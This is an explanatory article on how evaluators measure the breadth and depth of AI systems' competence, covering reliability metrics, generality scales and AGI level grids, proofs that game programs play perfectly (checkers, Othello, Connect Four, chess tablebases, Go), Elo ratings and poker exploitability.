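# How the breadth and depth of an AI system's competence are measured

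## What do breadth and depth of competence mean?

In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), competence is what a system can reliably do, and evaluators describe it by its depth and breadth. Depth is how difficult a task the system can do within one domain, and how reliably. Breadth is the range of domains in which it reaches a stated level of depth. A chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has great depth and almost no breadth. A chatbot that answers easy questions on any school subject but fails the hard ones is broad but shallow. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the range of mental work that people can, include both depth and breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for instance, requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency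 means depth.

### Systems, items, scores and domains

An item is the smallest unit of a test, such as a question, a task or a game position. A score summarises how a system did on a collection of items, most often as the share it got right. A domain is a set of tasks that an evaluation's designer has grouped together, such as algebra or chess endgames. Another designer could group the tasks differently.

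The system being measured is whatever takes the test. A modern AI product usually consists of a trained model with standing instructions, tools for searching the web or running code, and sometimes other models it can call on. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing all of these together, because developers often keep the system's inner workings private and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that this approach has drawbacks. A test of memory for historical events stops measuring memory once the system can look the events up, and the intelligence that evaluators credit to a model depends on the software around it as well as on the model itself.

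A score is evidence of competence but can overstate or understate it. Cognitive scientists have separated competence from performance since the linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate it with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Language models can also perform worse than their competence would allow. In one experiment that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, researchers tested whether models track grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better English and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to each. The probabilities often revealed more grammatical competence than the answers did, since answering also required the separate skill of judging sentences on request. In another case, models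 given a few worked examples did as well as humans or better on deeply nested sentences. Humans had seemed to do better when only they received instructions and practice.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule that a single test result can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. That definition suits a scientist asking what a model has learned, but it is too generous for anyone who has to depend on the system. For them, the definition must keep the word "reliably" and state the conditions.

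### The hardest task and the easy task done every time

"Depth" covers two quantities, the hardest task a system can do and how reliably it does easier ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) call these the capability ceiling and the reliability floor. Their test measures the floor with 544 elementary prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants. In one prompt, the system has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

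Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. If c of n runs are correct, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them is correct is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The chance that all k are correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If a model answers a prompt correctly in five runs out of six, its accuracy on a single try is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are all correct. The strictest measure multiplies pass^4 over the four prompts of a family, so a model gets full credit only if all sixteen answers are right.

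The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, and every family had at least one success in sixteen. These models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, sixteen in a row would be right only about 61% of the time. The observed figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families of tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Part of what looks like random error therefore comes from a group of easy tasks that the models handle badly, which is as much a matter of breadth as of depth.

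The test set, however, deliberately includes only prompts that at least one model on a panel of earlier models had failed, so 85.8% does not estimate how well leading models handle simple requests in general. Individual human raters, working without tools, solved 90.8% of the original prompts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found a similar separation in agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard collections of test tasks) and found that accuracy rose over 24 months of model releases while reliability barely improved. They also argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. For some of their metrics, this follows from the definition. Outcome consistency, for example, averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's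 success rate on repeated runs of the same task. An agent scores 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. This kind of consistency indicates depth only when it is reported together with which tasks the agent succeeds at.

### Two systems with the same score

Breadth is complicated to measure because two systems can have the same average score even when their successes are spread differently across domains. Suppose an evaluator tests two systems in four domains: chess endgames, algebra, translation and programming. Each domain has five levels of difficulty, which makes 20 cells, and a system solves a cell when it reaches a fixed success rate on the items in it. System A solves all five levels in chess endgames and only level 1 in the other three domains. System B solves levels 1 and 2 in every domain. Each solves 8 of the 20 cells, so their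 plain averages are equal.

AI systems differ in competence, and a natural way to compare them is to count the domains each has mastered. The count depends on how the evaluator defines mastery.

| Level required for mastery | Domains mastered by A | Domains mastered by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

System B is four times as broad as system A at level 2, but A is broader at level 3 because B has mastered nothing at that level. Both rankings are correct. Breadth can only be stated relative to a depth threshold, so a claim that one system is "more general" than another is incomplete without one. Breadth also depends on the required success rate. If B gets nine out of ten level 2 translation items right, it has mastered translation at that level if the evaluator requires 90%, but not if the evaluator requires 95%.

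One response is to look at all the thresholds together. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to an equal level of difficulty, however low that level is. They start from a curve ψ(h), the share of items of difficulty h that the agent solves. The area under the curve, Ψ, is the agent's capability. With M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, they define the spread as

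S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality as 1/S. A spread of zero means that the agent solves everything up to some point and nothing beyond it.

Each level in the example is one unit wide. For system A, the curve is at 1 across the first level and at 1/4 across the remaining four, which gives Ψ = 2, M = 3.5 and S = √3, or about 1.73. For system B, the curve is at 1 across two levels and then drops to 0, which gives Ψ = 2, M = 2 and S = 0. The two systems have equal capability, and B is fully general. A system that solved level 1 everywhere and nothing else would also be fully general, since generality in this sense does not depend on capability.

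The metric removes the need to pick a threshold but requires a common scale of difficulty. If level 3 in algebra is really as hard as level 5 in translation, the shapes of the curves change, and so do the spreads. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of difficulty function plays a prominent part in their account.

### Grids and degrees of generality

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes the best-known scheme for separating breadth from depth. The scheme is a grid. Its rows show performance, the paper's term for depth, and its two columns show generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance.

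| Level | Standard of performance | Examples of narrow systems | General systems as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
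| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The right-hand column reflects the models available when the table was made, and today's models are several generations newer. The game programs still belong where they were placed in the narrow column, including Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish for chess and AlphaGo for Go. Each program's row depends on how it compares with people. A program is "superhuman" if no human plays as well, however far it falls short of perfect play.

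A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on a few. If the levels in our example were the grid's levels, system A would count as a general system at level 1 and also as a narrow system at level 5. System B would count as a general system at level 2.

Other designers define the two axes differently. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses five levels of automation for depth and three scopes of generalisation for breadth. Depth there means how far the agent can work without human help. Measured breadth also depends on how much outside help is allowed. A forum post, *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, distinguishes contributing to many tasks from completing a task with little assistance. A calculator, for example, contributes to bookkeeping and bridge design but can't complete either task. An evaluator who counts contributions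 will therefore find far more breadth than one who counts only completed tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that a split between narrow and general is too coarse, because generality comes in degrees and forecasts of a system's impact depend on the degree. Above a null value, G.0, for a system that can do no task in any domain, they set out five:

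- G.1, mastery of one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives
- G.2, mastery of a set of closely related tasks
- G.3, successful work in several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- G.4, successful work in the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5, the entire range of human cognitive tasks

They place AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet (considered with its tools) at G.3.

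The objection applies more to the grid's two columns than to the definition behind them, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. For example, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but Morris and colleagues put it in the same column as AlphaGo, which played only Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use board games to illustrate G.2, so their scale could distinguish the two systems. However, AlphaZero's level depends on what counts as the system, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network alone would be at G.1.

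The finer scale is less explicit about depth, because its descriptions use words like "mastery" and "successfully" without attaching a percentile or a success rate. They still imply a depth threshold but don't state it. System B is at G.3 if level 2 counts as success, and at G.0 if only level 3 does. Unstated choices like this can decide large questions, such as whether current systems are AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that they are, because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, it checks the claim against several families of definition and finds that it holds only under a performance-based one. One person did the scoring, but the result depends on the definition in the same way that System B's rating depends on whether one reads the row for level 2 or level 3 above.

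### Closed and open sets of cases

Even with a threshold, evaluators must decide which tasks to count. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether any are compulsory. They think it is impossible to list everything a sufficiently general intelligence could do, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Under their scheme, evaluators can deny a system a level by finding a few tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To grant the level, they have to assume that any undiscovered failures are too rare or too odd to matter.

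The rules of chess determine every position that can arise in an endgame with a given small number of pieces. A computer can work through all of these positions, so it is possible to prove that a program plays every one correctly. System A's five levels in chess endgames could therefore rest on a proof. The texts that a translation system might be given can't all be listed, so an evaluator has to estimate system B's two levels in translation from its performance on a sample.

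## What does it take to prove that a program plays a game perfectly?

A program plays a game perfectly if it always gets the best result its opponent cannot prevent. A proof of this has to cover every reply the rules allow and establish the game-theoretic value, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake. A long winning record is not enough, because a stronger opponent may still appear.

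The value is simple to define when two players take turns, one player's gain is the other's loss, there is no chance or hidden information, and play always ends. Othello and Connect Four meet these conditions, as do chess and checkers once the rules settle what happens when a position repeats. Poker doesn't, because players can't see each other's cards.

Let p be a position, including whose turn it is and anything else on which the rules depend. Write M(p) for the legal moves and p·m for the position after move m. From the point of view of the player to move, the value is

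V(p) = the final result, if the game has ended at p,

V(p) = the maximum of −V(p·m) over all m in M(p), otherwise.

After a move it is the opponent's turn, so V(p·m) measures the opponent's result, and the minus sign converts it into the player's own. Game theorists call this the minimax recursion. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives it in this form and notes that scoring the final result differently makes a different game. If only winning, drawing and losing count, a player who can win often has several perfect moves, some of which become mistakes when the margin also counts.

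### A game with five stones

Suppose two players start with a pile of five stones and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last stone wins. A win scores +1 and a loss −1. When no stones are left, the player to move has just lost, so V(0) = −1. The values of larger piles follow by working upwards from zero.

| Stones left | Result of taking one | Result of taking two | Value | Best move |
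|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | −1 | game over |
| 1 | +1 | | +1 | take one |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | take two |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | both moves lose |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | take one |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | take two |

The first player wins by taking two stones. The opponent then faces three and has to leave one or two, which the first player takes. A first player who follows this strategy only moves from piles of five, two or one, so a proof that the first player wins can leave out what to do with four stones. A complete account of the game has to include that case, because the first player might wrongly begin by taking one.

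### Grades of solution

An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. The board game Hex has one. Two players place stones, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides of the board. A full board always contains exactly one winning connection, so there are no draws, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, follow the same strategy and also win, which is impossible because only one player can win. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof does not include that strategy, and nobody knows what it is on large boards.

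A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it against any reply. A strong solution gives the value and the best moves for every position that can arise in legal play.

A program can meet the standard for a weak solution and still play moves that most people would call mistakes. If a game is a draw from the start, a strategy that always draws is a valid weak solution, even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders. In the five-stone game, an extreme case, the second player loses against perfect play, so any strategy meets the standard for that player. If the first player wrongly takes one stone, the second player can win by taking one of the remaining four, but a weak solution doesn't require that move.

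### Searching backwards and forwards

The table for the five stones is a small example of retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works back. In chess, a program first lists the checkmates. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program repeats both steps until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win from them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, names Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers among the games that researchers have solved with retrograde analysis. A program using this method has to store or recompute a value for every position in the set, so it can't cover the whole of a large game.

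Alpha-beta search works forwards from a given position and skips moves that cannot affect the answer. In the five-stone game, a program that has found the win by taking two stones doesn't need to examine taking one, since no result is better than a win. More generally, the program keeps track of the result each side can already secure, and abandons a line of play as soon as one side has a better option elsewhere.

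If every position has b legal moves and the search looks d moves ahead, a full search visits about b^d positions, while alpha-beta search visits about b^(d/2) at best. To prove that a player can secure a result, the program needs only one good move at each of that player's turns but must consider every reply by the opponent, so the proof branches only at every second move. With ten legal moves and a depth of ten, these figures are ten billion and on the order of a hundred thousand. The saving depends on trying the best move first, and a program that always tries the worst move first saves nothing.

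Proof-number search is a method for choosing which position to examine next. For each unresolved position, the program keeps a lower bound on how many further positions it must settle to prove a given claim, such as "Black wins". When Black is to move, one winning move is enough, so the program takes the smallest bound among the moves. When White is to move, Black must win against every reply, so the program adds the bounds together. It then works on the part of the tree where the proof seems to require settling the fewest further positions. If one of Black's moves leaves White with two unresolved replies and another leaves thirty, the program starts with the first.

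Guesses can speed up such a search without weakening the proof. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, describe a solver for small Go boards that uses a simple statistical model to predict who will win from a position. They trained the model on the solver's earlier proofs, and on their benchmark it reduced the search effort by a factor of 2.8 compared with a hand-made rule. The predictions affect only the order in which the solver examines positions, so a bad prediction slows the search but doesn't change the value the solver proves.

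### Checkers

In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta announced a weak solution of checkers, after a project that began in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The team combined all three methods. It first used retrograde analysis to find the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion positions. It started with one piece and added one at a time, because a capture always leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose value is already in the database. The compressed database takes up 237 gigabytes.

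The forward search then had to connect the start of the game to this database. A managing program kept a tree of the unfinished proof and used proof-number search to select which positions to examine next. It sent each one to a solver, which ran an alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds and, if that failed to settle the position, a form of proof-number search for 100 seconds. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly and lines of play soon reach the database.

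The alpha-beta search used Chinook, the team's playing program, which also estimated who was ahead in unresolved positions. At first the manager treated large estimated advantages as wins and outlined the proof on that basis. It then raised the threshold for counting an advantage as a win in steps, until the proof contained only proven results.

Tournament checkers begins with three randomly chosen moves, which give roughly 300 openings. The team needed to solve only 19 of them. To show that Black can get at least a draw, the team took one of Black's seven possible first moves and examined all seven of White's replies, which gave seven openings. To show that Black can get no more than a draw, it had to find one good reply by White to each of Black's other six moves. This took one opening each for five of the moves and seven for the sixth, because the team chose a reply after which Black had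 seven continuations to rule out.

The stored proof tree contains about 10^7 positions, and each represents a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search took roughly 10^14 calculations. The team estimated that a database of all positions would fill about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, and that an alpha-beta search without a database would visit about 10^21 positions under very optimistic assumptions.

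A computation this long could contain errors, so the team verified its results and ran consistency checks throughout. Other people independently verified some of the computations. The team also compared the main lines of play with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis. It argued that an error would probably not affect the result, because a wrong value forty turns into the game would have to carry through every earlier choice back to the start. The team considered the chance of this vanishingly small.

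This last argument supports the value better than it supports the strategy. Even if a wrong value deep in the tree doesn't change the overall draw, the program could still play a losing move when it reaches that position. The argument also assumes that errors are isolated, but a bug could produce the same error in many places. The verification and consistency checks therefore matter more than the probability estimate.

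### Othello

Othello is much larger than checkers, with an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports a weak solution for the standard 8×8 board. Perfect play again leads to a draw.

Othello starts with 60 empty squares, and the computation worked down from there in two stages. Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, counting rotations and reflections of a position as one. Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each, then selected 2,587 positions whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.

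The second stage checked those estimates by solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in the process. When a position's solved value differed from its estimate, the procedure identified which further positions had to be solved, and it continued until none were left. The finished program looks up its moves in the results until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to search to the end of the game.

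Much of the effort went into positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Players would normally take the outcome of these positions for granted, but Takizawa points out that skipping them, whatever the threshold for "clearly ahead", would leave the game unsolved. Edax also took surprisingly long to solve some of them, perhaps because its estimates are less accurate for positions that rarely occur in real games.

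Takizawa's argument for correctness is similar to the one for checkers. Most of the computation ran on machines whose memory detects and corrects errors, and a stray error would be very unlikely to change the result from a draw. The code and raw results are public, so anyone who doubts the result for a position can solve it again.

Nobody appears to have published an independent recomputation of the whole Othello proof. In March 2024, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, noted that no one had yet replicated the result. Other researchers have accepted it. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), for example, lists Othello as weakly solved alongside checkers. Such citations show that the result is well regarded, but they don't verify the computation.

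### Exact play after an opponent's mistake

Takizawa's Othello program always gets at least a draw, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's blunder. A strong solution would fix this, but it would require an enormous amount of computation because it would also cover positions that arise only when the program itself has played badly. Semi-strong solving, which Takizawa defined in 2026, leaves out most of those positions.

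The program always plays a best move and uses a fixed rule to choose between equally good ones. The opponent may play any legal move. The certified region is the set of all positions that can then arise, whether the program moves first or second. A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position in this region, and the program's best move whenever it is the program's turn.

In the five-stone game, the certified region includes a pile of four, because the program may play second against someone who starts by taking one stone, and it then has to find the win. The region includes every pile in a game this small, but in larger games it can be a tiny fraction of the positions that legal play can reach.

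Takizawa computes such solutions with a modified alpha-beta search. At the opponent's turns, the search covers every legal move. At the program's turns, it finds the best move and its exact value, but needs only a quick search to show that each alternative is no better. In an idealised game that lasts d moves, with b legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, the work grows at most in proportion to d × b^(d/2), which is a factor of d more than for a weak solution. A strong solution by full enumeration takes about b^d.

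The counts for Connect Four, on the usual board of seven columns and six rows, show how much the grades differ in practice.

| Grade | What the solution has to provide | Positions in Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the starting value and a strategy that secures it | 96,450,672 |
| Semi-strong | exact values in the certified region and the program's best moves there | 499,443,974 |
| Strong | values and best moves for all positions that legal play can reach | 4,531,985,219,092 |

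The semi-strong solution covers about five times as many positions as the weak one, and the strong solution about 9,000 times as many as the semi-strong one. The weak and semi-strong proofs already differ at the opening move, where the weak proof covers one choice and the semi-strong proof has to cover all seven, because the program may be playing second and its opponent can choose any of them.

The weak and semi-strong counts assume ideal move ordering. Takizawa used an existing strong solution of Connect Four as an oracle, a source of proven correct answers, to try the best move first at every position. A solver without an oracle would often try worse moves first and visit more positions. The counts leave out the work of building the oracle, so they compare how much each kind of proof has to cover, not how long it takes to find one. They also depend on the rule for choosing between equally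 good moves, and Takizawa tested only one such rule.

Checking a solution takes more information than playing from it. Playing against the program requires the values and moves in the certified region. Anyone verifying the solution also needs evidence that the moves the program rejects are no better, or has to recompute it. In Connect Four, the playable part contains about 342 million positions and the additional evidence about 157 million.

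Takizawa also solved Othello semi-strongly on a smaller, six-by-six board, where the proportions were very different. The playable part has about 97 million positions, and the evidence has about 42.9 billion. Someone can therefore download and use a solution that contains less than 1% of its proof. An attempt to list every position that legal play can reach on the same board ran out of storage after passing 4.4 trillion positions, with only 25 of the 36 squares filled.

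Whether outsiders can check a solution depends on what its makers publish. The Alberta team kept only the top of the checkers proof tree, because the full tree would have filled many tens of terabytes. Its program recomputes the missing parts on request, in about two minutes per query. Kharma and Schintke report that earlier solutions of empty Go boards appeared without the programs that produced them, so nobody can reproduce those runs. They released their own solver's source code, with the exact command and outcome of every run.

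### Chess endgames

No one has even weakly solved chess from its starting position, but databases called tablebases contain strong solutions to its endgames. A complete tablebase gives the value of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Chess programs have long used tablebases. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a database of five-piece endings and some six-piece ones.

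The largest complete tablebases cover seven pieces, or about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions. The first publicly accessible set, Lomonosov, came out in 2012 and took up about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set in de Man's more compact Syzygy format, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The set takes up more than 18 terabytes.

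With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. In February 2026 Lichess published a partial set, built by Marc Bourzutschky and put online with the help of Niklas Fiekas. It takes up about 69 terabytes. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the set covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn stand on the same file and block each other's way to promotion. It excludes very unequal positions in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

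These positions can be solved separately because neither pawn can promote until a capture takes place. Every move therefore leads either to another position in the set or, if it is a capture, to a seven-piece position whose value is already in the older tablebases.

Most eight-piece endings do not have this property. A pawn that reaches the last rank almost always becomes a queen, but in rare positions the correct move is to promote it to a rook, bishop or knight. To solve the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly, a program needs 175 eight-piece endings. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need eight, but some of its values would be wrong. An ordinary chess program can safely ignore such rare cases, but missing even one would invalidate a proof.

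The partial set contains 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in real games. The first figure weights all legal positions equally, while the second weights them by how often they occur. The share is higher in real games because all eight pairs of opposing pawns are on the board at the start, and at least one pair often survives until only eight pieces remain. A proven solution can therefore cover very little or a great deal of its domain, depending on how an evaluator weights the cases.

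In a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that only one move, a bishop move into the corner, would have held the draw. The new tablebase confirms this in a single lookup.

A complete eight-piece set is still a long way off. De Man, who posts on a chess programming forum as syzygy, has written a generator that can in principle build it on ordinary hardware, but did not expect the set before the end of 2030 (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). Later in the same discussion, Koistinen and syzygy (2026) compared estimates. The 2,520 eight-piece tables would together take up about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Koistinen suggested that the computation might take about three years with 150 large hard drives. Syzygy thought this far too optimistic and put the time on a single machine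 at "many decades". At a month each, the 792 tables with exactly one pawn would alone take more than sixty years.

### Changed rules, other positions and other tasks

A proof applies only to the rules used in it, and a small change to those rules can make it wrong. Under the fifty-move rule in chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The new eight-piece tables count moves to the next capture or promotion, or to checkmate, without accounting for this rule. They include a win in 584 moves, which IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes as strictly theoretical because it requires the players to ignore the rule. The tables are correct for chess without the fifty-move rule, which differs slightly from tournament chess. The seven-piece Syzygy tables do account for the rule.

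Kharma and Schintke measured how a rule change affects the result of perfect play in Go. Players surround territory and capture stones, and some captures could repeat forever if the rules allowed it. Most earlier solutions used a ban on immediate recapture, with special conventions for longer cycles. Positional superko, part of the Chinese rules, forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. On a 4×7 board, Black wins by 28 points, the whole board, under the simpler rules but by only 12 under superko. Kharma and Schintke also identified the move at which the previously published line of perfect play fails.

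Such changes in value are rare. Of the boards they compared, only the two-by-two and four-by-seven boards have different values under the two sets of rules. But nobody could have known which boards would change without solving them again.

Superko also makes the proof much harder, because the legality of a move depends on the game's whole history. The same board can therefore have different values if it was reached in different ways. Solvers normally save a lot of work by storing a position's value and reusing it when another sequence of moves leads there, but under superko the reused value can be wrong.

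Kharma and Schintke proved when a stored proof remains valid after a different history. The new history must not contain any board that the winner has to create in the proof, since superko would then forbid the winner's move. The loser must not gain any moves that superko had ruled out before, but can lose moves to superko, because the winner already had an answer to them. A third condition concerns earlier captures in the territory that the winner claims. Reusing proofs under these conditions reduced the search effort by a factor of about 6,000. The solver solved the five-by-five board in 16 minutes on six processor threads, compared with more than five hours for the previous best program on six processes. The largest boards it has solved have 30 points, while a standard Go board has 361.

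Even with the right rules, the guarantee covers only certain positions. Checkers is strongly solved only for positions with ten pieces or fewer, about one position in 13 million. Elsewhere, the weak solution guarantees at least a draw only if the program has followed its strategy from the start. The guarantee may not hold if the program takes over a game from someone else or analyses a position that a user has set up. A semi-strong solution has the same limit. A different but equally good move can lead outside the certified region, because the region depends on the rule for breaking ties.

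A proof that a program plays one game perfectly does not show how well it does any other task, even playing a closely related game. Six-by-six and eight-by-eight Othello differ only in board size, but Takizawa had to solve each separately.

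## How good is strong play that has not been proved perfect?

Nobody has solved chess or full-sized Go, so nobody has proved that the best programs play these games perfectly. These programs are usually rated by the games they win and lose. A rating measures how a program does on average against the opponents it has played. It doesn't measure how far the program is from perfect play, or how badly it could lose to a new opponent.

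### Elo ratings

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number R. The difference between two players' numbers predicts their average score against each other, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings should score 50% each. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

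Evaluators of AI systems often calculate all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player i a strength γ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) find the strengths that best fit the observed results and convert them to Elo ratings with R = 400 log₁₀ γ. Multiplying every strength by the same number shifts every rating equally and changes no prediction, so only the differences between ratings carry information, and a single rating such as 1300 has meaning only relative to a chosen zero point.

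Giving each player a single number also implies that players can be ranked by strength, which isn't always true. Suppose five people play rock-paper-scissors, each playing all the others. One always chooses rock, one always chooses paper and three always choose scissors. Rock scores 3 points out of 4, each scissors player scores 2, and paper scores 1. Rock therefore gets the highest rating and paper the lowest, so the formula predicts that rock will usually beat paper, although paper always beats rock. With three paper players and one scissors player instead, rock would come last.

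The ranking of programs can also depend on how an evaluator counts results. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of programs for a card game with hidden cards, compares Bradley–Terry ratings with a ranking by the number of opponents each program beats over a long match. It describes two programs that the methods rank in opposite order. Large wins raise a Bradley–Terry rating more than narrow ones, so a program that beats weak opponents by wide margins can be rated above one that narrowly beats every opponent.

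### Exploitability

Exploitability replaces the average opponent with the worst one. It is the amount a strategy loses, relative to the game's value, against the opponent that hurts it most. If v is the value and u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against strategy t, the exploitability of s is

e(s) = v − min u(s, t), taking the minimum over all t.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win scores +1 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each.

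| Opponent always chooses | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Player's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| paper | 40% | 30% | −0.1 |
| scissors | 30% | 40% | +0.1 |

An opponent who mixes the three choices gets an average of these results, so no mixture does better than always choosing paper. The player's exploitability is 0.1 per game. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

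Playing against a perfect opponent would not expose the 40/30/30 player's weakness, because a perfect opponent chooses each option a third of the time, and every strategy breaks even against that.

### Heads-up limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, describe Cepheus, a program that plays it almost perfectly. They first published this result in 2015. The game has about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points. Players can't see each other's cards, so a strategy has to choose actions the same way whichever hand the opponent holds. It also has to randomise between actions in the right proportions, or an opponent could infer the player's cards from the bets.

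Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision point it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it was using. It chose among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. Its algorithm, CFR+, resets any negative total to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time comes back into use as soon as it proves useful. The computation went through the whole game 1,579 times and took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

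The evidence that Cepheus plays well comes from a separate calculation of the most that any opponent could win against it on average. Once Cepheus's strategy is fixed, its probability of taking each action with each hand is known. An ideal opponent could use those probabilities to work out how likely each hidden hand is, and then choose the most profitable action. The calculation does this throughout the game tree. Researchers had long thought it infeasible for a game of this size, until a 2011 method sped it up. Bowling and colleagues checked their version on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies.

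Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets and serves as the unit of stakes.) To judge whether this is small, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing the ideal counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 ≈ 61.3 million hands.

The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over n hands has a standard deviation of 5/√n, which is about 0.00064 for a lifetime of play. A one-sided test at the 95% level requires a result 1.64 standard deviations from zero:

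1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds.

They rounded this to one thousandth. A strategy below that threshold has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finishing the lifetime ahead of its worst possible opponent. Cepheus, at 0.986 thousandths, has about a 6% chance, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved".

The threshold depends on how long people live, though the exploitability figure does not. Two computers could play a hundred lifetimes' worth of hands, which would make the loss obvious.

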